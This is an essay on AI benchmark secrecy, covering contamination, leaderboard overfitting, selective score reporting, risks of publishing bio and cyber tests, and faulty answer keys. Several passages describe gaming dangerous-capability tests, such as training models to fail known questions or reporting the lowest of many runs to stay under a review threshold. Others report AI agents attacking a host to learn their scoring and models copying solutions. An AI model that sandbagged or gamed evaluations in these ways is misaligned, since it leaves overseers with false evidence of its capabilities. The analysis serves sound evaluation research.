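A developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Contamination would then hurt the developer, because it could raise the score and cause a false alarm. To game the test, the developer would train the model to fail the known questions. Hiding the questions also guards against this kind of gaming.

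### How a hidden test wears out

A secret question may stay secret only until it is first used, because the company that runs the model can log it. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI excludes models that may have seen its SEAL questions. When Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to commercial models, they trusted that companies don't normally train on such material. They also kept a few finished problems out of the test in case the rest leaked.

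Each run of a hidden test adds to its exposure. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a language test with private questions and a public leaderboard, which has been run on more than 50 models in over 80 configurations. Models from three providers grade the translations, and they need the original English sentences to do so. A provider may therefore receive part of the test even when another company's model is being tested. Stored test material has also become a target. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked the hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

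Developers can also learn from a hidden test without seeing the answers, because each score reveals a little about them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this for Kaggle, a website that runs prediction competitions. Entrants get the questions but not the answers, submit their guesses, see their score and try again.

Suppose a competition has 500 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 lists of answers chosen by coin toss. About half of the lists will score above 50% by luck. The entrant combines those lists by taking the majority answer to each question. Each one matches the answer key on slightly more than half of the questions, so the combined list tends to match it on even more. By a standard approximation, the combined list will score about 60%, or about 71% if the entrant submits 500 lists. On any new set of questions, it would score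 about 50%.

Blum and Hardt ran this attack on 12,000 random answers, of which only 4,000 counted toward the leaderboard. The final entry scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but close to 50% on the other 8,000.

They also compared how fast the error can grow under different rules, including methods that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had developed for a more general problem. In the table, *k* is the number of submissions, *n* is the number of questions, and |*X*| is the number of different questions that could appear. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they give only the rate of growth. The last column applies them to a test with 4,000 questions.

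| Rule | Largest error grows like | Growth from 10 to 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores, all entries fixed in advance | √(log *k* / *n*) | 1.7 times |
| Ordinary scores, entries chosen after seeing earlier scores | √(*k* / *n*) | 10 times |
| Dwork and colleagues, fast method | *k*^(1/5) (log *k*)^(3/5) / *n*^(2/5) | 4.9 times |
| Dwork and colleagues, slow method | the smaller of (log *k*)^(3/7) (log \|*X*\|)^(1/7) / *n*^(2/7) and (log \|*X*\| log *k* / *n*)^(1/4) | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
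| The Ladder | (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3) | 1.1 times |

The first two rows show why feedback matters. A thousand entries do little harm if nobody has adjusted them, but can ruin the test if each builds on the last. Dwork and colleagues' methods limit the damage while still giving an accurate answer about every entry. Later work showed that, under a standard assumption about computing, no fast method can do this once the number of entries is much larger than the square of the number of questions.

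Blum and Hardt avoid this problem with a weaker guarantee. Their Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of two points and a previous best of 60%, an entry that gets 61% still shows as 60%, while one that gets 64% shows as 64%. An entrant therefore learns nothing from most coin-toss lists, and with this margin it can see only about 50 new scores, however many entries it submits. The Ladder needs longer tests, since halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times for ordinary scores on fixed entries. The protection also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if an entrant has ten accounts, the test must be about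 ten times as long.

These are worst cases, and real competitors may distort scores much less. Blum and Hardt studied 1,785 entries by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photos. The leading entries did no better on the 3,600 leaderboard questions than on the 8,400 that Kaggle had held back, and if anything slightly worse. This may be because people often check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best, which is in effect the Ladder's rule.

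An evaluator therefore has a reason to restrict results as well as questions, but only the results a developer gets while it is still adjusting a model. Telling the developer whether a draft model is over the threshold reveals much less than giving it a percentage score for every draft. Publishing a single score for each finished model reveals little more.

### Choosing the best of many scores

A developer can get a misleading score from a hidden test more simply, without any feedback, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

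If a model would get 50% right in the long run, its score on a 500-question test has a standard error, the typical size of the luck in one score, of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the developer tests 27 equally good versions and their luck is independent, the best will score about 54.5% on average. The extra 4.5 points, about two standard errors, are due to luck alone. With ten versions the gain is about 3.4 points, and with three it is 1.9.

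*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the reports of Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena, found all 27 Meta versions within a single month. It combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Chatbot Arena's organisers let a few companies test versions privately without announcing the policy, and didn't require them to publish every score.

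Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to copy because users type in whatever they like, but developers can still learn what kinds of questions they ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received under 30% between them. They also trained models with different amounts of this data. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They attribute the increase to the model fitting the Arena rather than becoming better overall.

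The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the organisers about how rarely its own model appeared. They propose publishing every score, including those of private versions, and capping the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. The calculation above suggests that publishing matters more than the cap, since picking the best of three versions still adds almost two points on a 500-question test.

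The 4.5-point figure is probably too high for real models, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong. Their scores therefore rise and fall together depending on which questions are chosen, which leaves less variation to select from. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this in five versions of a small Qwen model. The correlation between their scores was 0.46 when individual questions were treated as randomly chosen, and 0.92 when subjects were. A correlation of *r* multiplies the gain from selection by √(1 − *r*), so 4.5 points becomes 3.3 at 0.46 and 1.3 at 0.92.

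Outsiders can't make this correction for a real company because they don't know how many versions it tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each level of similarity, how many hidden versions a company could have tried before its published lead stopped counting as evidence. They applied this to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on an older public leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the company had tested only one version, so ordinary sampling error was a much larger problem on that leaderboard than hidden versions.

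Choosing which score to submit can also make a dangerous model look safe. In the invented test of 200 cyber tasks, the model scored 65%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, and a score of 60% triggered a review. A developer that tested 27 equally capable versions and submitted only the lowest score could expect to report about 58%, if the random errors in the scores were independent, and avoid the review without seeing any of the questions. Evaluators can prevent this by running the test themselves on the version the developer will release and recording every attempt.

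## Would publishing biological and cyber tests help attackers?

Besides keeping scores accurate, the main reason to hide a test's questions is that someone might use them to do harm. People who make this argument may have different worries. A reader might learn something dangerous from a question or its answer. Someone building a harmful model might use the test to train it or to check progress. And a government's test might reveal what that government knows, fears or can do. Each worry is a reason to hide different parts of a benchmark.

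### Questions that teach

Several parts of a test can reveal dangerous information. The answer key shows which plausible answer experts consider right. For free-response questions, the grading rubric may reveal even more, because it lists what a complete answer must contain. A question alone usually reveals less, though it can hint at which step in a process tends to go wrong.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, accepted that a collection of sensitive questions would help attackers, and tried to write a test they could still publish. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost over $200,000 to develop. It has 4,157 questions in one version of the paper and 3,668 in the version published in the conference proceedings. The team divided knowledge into general science, expert knowledge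 close to a hazard, and knowledge of the hazard itself, and wrote questions only about the expert knowledge. A question might cover research that normally comes before a dangerous step, a related topic, or one component of an attack.

The team then dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls.

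In the process it removed 122 biology questions and kept them as a private set. It tested two models on the public and private questions before and after unlearning, a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. At both stages, each model scored about the same on both sets. One of the models, Yi-34B, fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on the public biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. So the harmless public questions measured roughly the same thing as the sensitive private ones. Two fairly small models are limited evidence, and the match may not hold for models that can do more than recall facts. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator can often replace a dangerous question with a safer one and learn nearly as much.

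Dangerous questions may also be a small part of a test. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, has 3,773 knowledge items, of which 3,469 (92%) cover prerequisite general science. It has a separate set of 200 queries about causing harm. The owner of a test like this could publish the general items and withhold the harmful queries.

The worry about teaching attackers is therefore a reason to withhold particular questions, answers and rubrics, but not the number of questions or how well models do on them. Li and colleagues published both for their private set.

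### Tests as tools for building a harmful model

A published test can help attackers improve a model even if they learn nothing from reading the tasks. Suppose a criminal group wants to make an open model better at breaking into networks. It trains four versions on different material and runs each on the 200 invented cyber tasks. The versions score 35%, 41%, 44% and 58%, so the group keeps the last one and repeats the process with it. Without the test, the group would have to try each version on real networks, which is slower and might alert the victims.

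Filtering out sensitive questions doesn't stop attackers from using a test to choose between versions of a harmful model. A question can be harmless to read and still show whether a model has become more dangerous. The better the harmless questions stand in for the dangerous ones, the more useful they are for this. The close match Li and colleagues found between the two is reassuring about what their questions teach, but it makes this use more plausible.

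The test may not help an attacker much, though. Li and colleagues used WMDP to compare ways of removing dangerous knowledge from models, but they didn't train their own method on its questions. They used published biology papers and material from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker who wanted to teach a model dangerous knowledge could use much of the same material, and the test would only show which attempt had worked best.

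Chemistry offers a partial precedent. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people could redirect AI systems for designing medicines toward toxic molecules. An automated search for good results can therefore become a search for harmful ones if someone changes the goal. But that work concerned design systems and did not require a public benchmark.

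For cyber tests, the closest evidence comes from Armadin, a company that uses AI to look for weaknesses in its customers' defences. Its co-founder David Slater said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. If so, a criminal group with similar skills could presumably do the same. But Slater also called the public benchmarks "useless" and said the field was far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. A group that trained its model on those benchmarks might get a model that is good mainly at benchmarks. Tests with *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of more than 10,000 cyber test items, similarly showed that a model's knowledge of computer security does not imply an ability to attack or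 defend.

To use a test this way, an attacker needs the tasks and a way to score the answers. The owner of a multiple-choice biology test could publish the questions and withhold the answer key, which would stop anyone who didn't have an expert to write a new one. That doesn't work for most cyber tests, because a model succeeds by finding a secret string in a simulated network, and the attacker can see that it has succeeded without a key. The owner would have to withhold the network itself. Withholding the formula that turns marks into an overall score would achieve very little in either case, since anyone can count correct answers.

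### What a government's test gives away

Suppose the NSA builds a task around a flaw in a common router that the manufacturer doesn't know about. Publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers and show foreign governments that the agency can get into those routers. Even if the tasks stayed secret, a detailed list of the skills tested could help a rival guess which systems the agency is worried about. These risks are a good reason to classify the tasks and the detailed list, and perhaps a model's score on each skill.

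Private groups have made different choices about such lists. Li and colleagues thought that an open benchmark could not list every area of biology with dangerous uses, so they kept some topics out of WMDP. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, publicly names the groups of viruses covered by its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. A panel of experts chose those groups because they were especially concerned about misuse. A government's list might reveal more than SecureBio's, because officials may have drawn it up from secret intelligence.

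The US government has not treated the general subject of its tests as secret. Executive Order 14409 says that the classified benchmark will cover advanced cyber capabilities, and Scale AI's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject of DualChem. A foreign government that couldn't see the tasks would learn little from knowing that the pass mark is 60%. The better reason to hide a pass mark is to keep developers from gaming the test by aiming just below it.

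An attacker probably couldn't use a test's margin of error or a one-sentence statement of its purpose. Overall scores might help, since a ranking can show an attacker which model to choose.

### How owners release their tests

FORTRESS, a Scale AI benchmark, has this kind of ranking. It consists of requests for help with weapons, terrorism and other crimes, which experts wrote to get past a model's safeguards. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues describe 1,010 of these prompts in *FORTRESS*, and 500 are public. Each prompt has a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what the response contains. Three language models answer each question, and the majority decides. If the majority answers yes to three of five questions, the response gets a risk score of 60. Scale AI's *Fortress* page lists average risk scores of 74.39 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

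Publishing the scores seems worthwhile. They could point an attacker to DeepSeek-R1, but he could learn much the same by sending a few requests to each model, and a company choosing a model for its customers has good reason to want a careful comparison. Scale also published 500 prompts and their rubrics, which give attackers more than the scores do, because together they form an automatic measure of how useful a model is to criminals. Scale says that it keeps the other prompts private "to prevent data contamination", and does not mention danger. Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS*, a guide to running the public prompts, says that they use only unclassified information.

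Scale keeps all of DualChem private for the same reason, rather than for safety. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and the researchers chose processes that could produce either something useful or something harmful. Scale reported that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as possibly dangerous, and got about half of the dual-use questions right. Anyone with access to a model can therefore already get many of the answers, though mixed with a lot of wrong ones.

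The safety case for restricting questions is stronger for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The article explains that few people have learned to work with dangerous viruses because doing so has traditionally required long training and access to special laboratories. Good troubleshooting advice could lower these barriers.

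SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of the test and restricts access to the remaining questions, but it is much more open about results. In its assessment of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported a score of 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. It also reported that in other tests the model sometimes refused a request and then gave part of the answer anyway. It published an example with brackets in place of the dangerous goal and the correct answers, so readers can see how the safeguard failed without learning what the model revealed.

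Developers can still use the restricted questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second version of the virology test, dated July 2026, with 279 questions. Beam's developers ran the 107 that don't require images, along with 100 questions from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

Cybench is a public set of cyber security challenges in the style of professional hacking competitions. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, calls it a commonly used industry benchmark in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, and also has a private set. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* notes that many established cyber tests use flaws that have already been explained in public. Publishing tests like these gives attackers little new information, and the main harm is to the accuracy of the scores.

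*FrontierCyber* describes a different kind of test, which Irregular introduced in late June 2026. The model attacks real phones, databases and other systems with their usual defences switched on. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints. It sets a goal, such as reaching a phone's contacts from its web browser, and hides a secret string that the model can obtain only by achieving that goal. Because nobody knows in advance how to solve most of the challenges, Irregular estimates each one's difficulty before the run and revises the estimate afterwards.

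The questions in this test are harmless, since any thief already wants to read the contacts on a phone. The solutions are dangerous because a model that succeeds against up-to-date software has found a flaw that may affect everyone who uses that software. Early runs turned up several previously unknown flaws, and in one run a model combined at least two of them to get at private information on a phone. Irregular announced this without identifying the phone or the flaws, and is reporting the flaws to the manufacturers so they can fix them.

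Irregular has published the design, the scoring approach and a few examples, and has promised a fuller report. It has not said how many challenges there are. Irregular's paper on an earlier test, *CyScenarioBench*, gives contamination as the reason for keeping that test secret.

| Test | What the public can see | What the owner withholds | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 4,157 or 3,668 questions, depending on the version | 122 biology questions and some topics | Danger |
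| Virology Capabilities Test | Topics, scores and comparisons with experts | 322 questions, or 279 in the second version | Apparently danger |
| FORTRESS | 500 prompts with rubrics, the scoring method and scores | About 510 prompts | Contamination |
| DualChem | Subject areas and headline scores | All 600 questions | Contamination |
| Cybench | The tasks | Nothing | None |
| FrontierCyber | Design, scoring approach and a few examples | Most challenges and all details of new flaws | Danger, for the flaws |

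The reason for secrecy affects how long it should last. If an owner hides questions only to keep scores accurate, it can publish them once it retires the test. A flaw in a phone is dangerous until the manufacturer has fixed it and most people have installed the fix. After that, a challenge based on the flaw no longer tests whether models can discover unknown flaws, so Irregular loses little by publishing the solution. Knowledge about making a virus more dangerous remains a risk indefinitely.

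Some older biology tasks may be ready for release. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer give useful information about what new models can do. Recent progress shows up mainly in difficult tasks, which researchers also expect to matter most for real risks. Hiding a question protects very little if every widely available model can already answer it. The case for secrecy is much stronger for difficult questions that only the newest models can answer.

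### Textbooks and home-made tests

Those who doubt that publishing these tests is dangerous point out that much of the material is already public. Li and colleagues write that even some of the more specialised biology topics in their own test consist mainly of knowledge that a person with little skill can easily find online.

A list of public facts can still save an attacker time, because experts have picked the relevant ones and checked the answers. But they would probably save more time by asking a model, which can also answer follow-up questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from models, despite the safeguards.

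The textbook argument is less convincing for the Virology Capabilities Test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the announcement of the test, reports that virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, so the answers evidently aren't easy to look up. OpenAI's o3 model scored about twice as high, and the announcement notes that publicly released models had overtaken the experts many months before anyone measured it.

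An attacker with the full answer key would have correct answers to 322 laboratory problems, but probably not to the one he needs to solve. A model that gets about half of such questions right can at least try to solve that problem, although he may not be able to tell its good advice from its bad advice. For most attackers, then, a capable model with weak safeguards would be more useful than the test. The announcement calls for strong safeguards on models and for limiting unrestricted versions to researchers at institutions that meet biosafety standards.

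The other sceptical reply is that capable attackers can write their own tests. This is plausible for cyber attacks. Hacking competitions produce suitable challenges, and Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* says that AI evaluators started with multiple-choice questions and then borrowed from these competitions. The UK's AI Security Institute has also released Inspect Cyber, software that makes cyber tests quicker to build. A group that can train a model to hack can probably also put together a few hundred practice tasks. FrontierCyber would be harder to copy, because it took Irregular six months and needs racks of real phones and routers.

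It's less plausible that attackers could write their own biology tests. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, and the virology test needed dozens of specialists. A government with a weapons programme could afford either, so hiding the tests would barely slow it down. A small group with good programmers and no biologists could not easily write a replacement. Secrecy probably helps most against groups like this, which can train a model but can't judge its answers. But they would still have to do the laboratory work, and a high score on a written test wouldn't show whether they could.

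### Evidence of actual harm

There is no documented case of an attacker using a published biological or cyber benchmark to plan an attack or build a harmful model. Armadin's rapid progress on public tests and the redirected medicine-design systems show that some of the steps are possible, but neither case involved an attacker.

The lack of a known case in which a published test helped an attacker is only weak evidence that publication is safe. Attackers have no reason to say which tests they used, and investigators may never find out if a test can be downloaded anonymously. Owners have also tended to withhold the tests that worry experts most, so the public record mostly covers questions that someone had already judged safe enough to publish.

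The benefits of publication are easier to show. Li and colleagues complained that private tests held back research on making models safer, because outside researchers had nothing to measure their methods against. With their public test, anyone can check the claim that their unlearning method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Others can also look for side effects. The paper itself reports that the method removed harmless introductory virology along with the dangerous knowledge.

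An owner who is unsure whether publishing a test would help attackers can share the questions with researchers who identify themselves instead of posting them publicly. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), a researcher named Pannu argues for this approach to virus data used to train models, rather than to tests. Pannu says legitimate researchers should have access, but nobody should post the data where "no one can track who downloads it". Pannu also says developers have no expert-backed guidance on which virus data poses a meaningful risk, so some guess what to leave out.

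## What goes wrong when outsiders cannot check a test?

Hiding a test from people who might exploit it also hides it from people who might find its mistakes, and those mistakes can be serious. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mostly private set of very hard mathematics questions. By then AI companies had been quoting FrontierMath scores for a year and a half. Even with a perfect answer key, a test can measure something other than what its holder claims, and the holder may have financial reasons to favour some models. Outsiders who can see only the scores have trouble spotting any of these problems.

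### Wrong answer keys

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced several hundred unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Epoch released five sample problems and kept the rest private. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about one in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues called this error rate comparable to that of other major tests, and promised more reviews and more rewards for reporting errors.

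The later figure was about eight times as high. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. People then checked the problems, and Epoch released a new version on 12 June, 19 months after the benchmark's launch. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350.

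The two error rates aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had added problems since 2024 and may have counted smaller faults the second time, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, so a reviewer is tempted to follow the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently, and can then repeat the author's mistake. Strong AI models do solve the problems independently, so when one keeps giving an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch had already found two faulty problems while grading OpenAI's GPT-5.2, perhaps in this way. Several versions of the model deserved credit they had not received.

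The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's announcements. So the faulty version still ranked models reasonably well on these problems, but it understated how many they could solve.

Publishing the problems might not have exposed the errors sooner. In March 2025 a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students, wrote in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the first of Epoch's public samples contained a formula that made no sense. He had spotted it in five minutes, yet apparently nobody else had reported it in the four months the problem had been public. The problem's author agreed that the formula was wrong, but said AI models seemed to have interpreted it as he intended.

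SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, had many more outside readers. Researchers at Scale AI described it in a September 2025 paper, according to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* counts 731 tasks in the test's public set. OpenAI recommended the test to other developers in February 2026, and the next day a critic replied on the forum LessWrong with *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, about ten months after the test came out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, or roughly 220 of the 731.

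OpenAI was an outsider to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale built, and its method for checking the test depended on having the tasks. It gave AI agents the code for each task and let them run the checks and look for common faults. Five software engineers then independently reviewed each task the agents had flagged, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. The engineers judged that 9.4% of tasks had checks that tested too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents had found this fault in only 4.1%. Other tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, because Scale had taken them from real software projects that nobody had written as tests.

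The top score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If OpenAI's estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Lenient checks could explain some of those points, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

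OpenAI has an interest in declaring a task broken when its own models fail it. Because the tasks are public, other people can check. One reader of the LessWrong post had gone through the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, but got no reply after reporting this to the test's maintainers. If OpenAI's 30% is reduced by the 9.4% with lenient checks, about 21% remains, which is within the reader's range. (The subtraction is rough because some tasks had several faults.)

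Outsiders also found errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert questions released in January 2025, most of them public. Six months later FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the text-only biology and chemistry questions with a program that searches research papers, and had experts review a sample. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that is probably not a gas. The exam's organisers later estimated expert disagreement at about 18% for a similar group of questions. FutureHouse could not have checked the exam without access to its questions and answers.

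Outsiders found errors after six and ten months, and Epoch found its own errors after 19. These are too few cases to show that public tests get corrected sooner, and SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit of it. But publication lets other people check the correction as well as the original test. Apart from Epoch and its reviewers, only OpenAI can check whether the new FrontierMath answers are right, and it has access to most of them.

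### What a faulty key does to a pass mark

In the invented test of 200 cyber tasks, where solving 120 (60%) triggers a review, luck alone causes some mistakes. A model with a true success rate of 57% solves 114 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so it will still reach 120 in about one run in five.

Now suppose that 20 of the 200 tasks reject correct answers. A model that should score 66% can succeed only on the other 180, so it solves about 119 on average. Its expected score is 59%, just below the line. If those 20 tasks instead accepted any answer, the weaker model would gain. It would solve 57% of the 180 sound tasks and get credit for the other 20, for an expected score of 61%.

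The table gives each model's chance of reaching 60%, using the normal approximation and assuming the faulty tasks are no harder or easier than the rest.

| True success rate | State of the test | Expected score | Chance of review, 200 tasks | Chance of review, 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | All tasks sound | 57% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 57% | A tenth accept any answer | 61% | 68% | 90% |
| 66% | All tasks sound | 66% | 97% | Almost 100% |
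| 66% | A tenth reject correct answers | 59% | 46% | 28% |

Adding tasks to a test nearly eliminates errors due to luck, but it makes errors due to a bad answer key worse, because the larger test measures the wrong score more precisely. An evaluator who publishes a margin of error without ever auditing the key can therefore give the public more confidence than the test justifies.

In a test of dangerous abilities, an answer key that rejects correct answers can keep a capable model below the score that triggers a review. FrontierMath's errors seem to have been mostly of this kind, since scores rose after Epoch fixed them. A developer whose model loses points to a bad key has good reason to complain on an ordinary leaderboard, but not when a score of 59% on a danger test spares the model a review, even if its engineers notice that the model solved a task and got no credit. The evaluator therefore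 loses one of its most motivated sources of corrections, and if it also hides the tasks from the public, it has to find nearly all of the errors itself.

### Tests of something else

A test can also mislead people about what its score means, even if it grades every answer correctly. Truong and colleagues give the example of a test that is presented as a measure of general intelligence but mostly covers coding or factual recall. If the test's holder hides its design, outsiders cannot see the mismatch.

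FrontierMath shows that publishing a test's design may not be enough for people to understand its scores. Epoch publishes the instructions it gives to models, the software they can use, the limit on how much they can write and the scoring rule. Even so, experts misjudged what a good score meant. When OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, expected the model to win an easy gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

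The former medallist tested this idea on o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own run. He couldn't get it to solve any recent Olympiad problem, and on Hungarian school competitions it did somewhat worse than he had at about 15. He suspected the answer format explained the gap. FrontierMath needs answers that a program can check, which may favour problems with long calculations over those that need an original proof. He also found it notable that o3-mini scored 28% on the problems OpenAI described as challenging, almost as high as on the whole set. A mathematician who had written some of the problems replied that some answers were much easier to guess than others.

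He may have underestimated the model, since he used the ordinary chat version. In Epoch's own run, o3-mini scored only 11%, and Glazer explained that OpenAI's version spent far longer on each problem and caught many of its own mistakes. But this makes the score harder to interpret. One model scored 11% and 32% on nearly the same problems, and readers who couldn't see the problems couldn't tell what either score implied about its mathematical ability. Today's models are much stronger, but readers still can't tell from a percentage which kinds of problems they solve.

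Sometimes the person who wrote a question is wrong about what it tests. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch describes a problem in its hardest tier that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, but seemed to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Searching the literature is a useful skill, but not the one the author meant to test. Epoch could see this because it had the problem and the model's working, while the public would have seen only that the model solved it.

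The invented cyber test could have the same problem. Suppose that 120 of its 200 tasks can be solved by running a free program that scans for well-known weaknesses. A model that can only run this program would score 60% and be sent to the reviewer, and the evaluator would report that it can break into company networks. A security expert who could see the tasks would notice the problem in an afternoon, but an expert who had only the published description could suspect it and have no way to show it.

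Evidence that a test measures what it claims comes partly from its questions and from how models answer them. Outsiders would lack some of that evidence under Truong and colleagues' proposal to publish a test's design and hide its questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that outsiders can't analyse individual errors on Scale's private SEAL tests. Glazer came to doubt that FrontierMath's privacy was worth the effort Epoch had to put into explaining it.

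### Evaluators with clients

An evaluator can also have a stake in the result. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Their main example is Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating both companies' models. A company in this position could design a private test around its clients' strengths. It could also favour its clients by accident, if the experts who write the training data also grade the answers and prefer the style they are used to.

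Bansal and Maini used language models in place of human experts to try to measure the accidental kind of bias. They chose GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked almost equally on Chatbot Arena, and had each model answer 10,000 instructions. They trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies answered about 800 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which answers were better.

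| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

GPT-4o rated the two copies nearly equal, while Claude rated the one trained on its own answers clearly higher. The first copy's rating differed by 44 points depending on the judge, when converted to the rating system that Chatbot Arena used. Companies have publicly boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points.

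The experiment can't show which judge was biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the difference may reflect how the two models judge. But both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by different totals. Perhaps Claude's copy really was better and GPT-4o marked it down, or perhaps the copies were equal and Claude favoured its own. Finding out would take a neutral third judge. Language models are also known to prefer their own writing, which doesn't prove that human graders do the same to the same degree. Bansal and Maini themselves report no sign of the effect in Scale's actual rankings. (Maini has a possible interest of his own, since he also works for DatologyAI, a company in the training-data business.)

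Their paper is therefore better evidence of a conflict of interest than of biased results. Bias is hard to establish when a test is private, because outsiders can't compare its questions with the training data the company sold. A similar difficulty arises, even without payment, when a government agency such as the NSA both sets a standard and judges models by it.

### The FrontierMath funding dispute

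When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't tell the public that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark. On 20 December, OpenAI presented o3 and reported that it had scored about 25%, when other models had scored less than 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark hadn't known about the funding. Epoch had told them to keep the problems out of email and online editing tools, and they had signed confidentiality agreements. The contractor believed most of them expected the questions and answers to stay entirely private, with only Epoch running the test.

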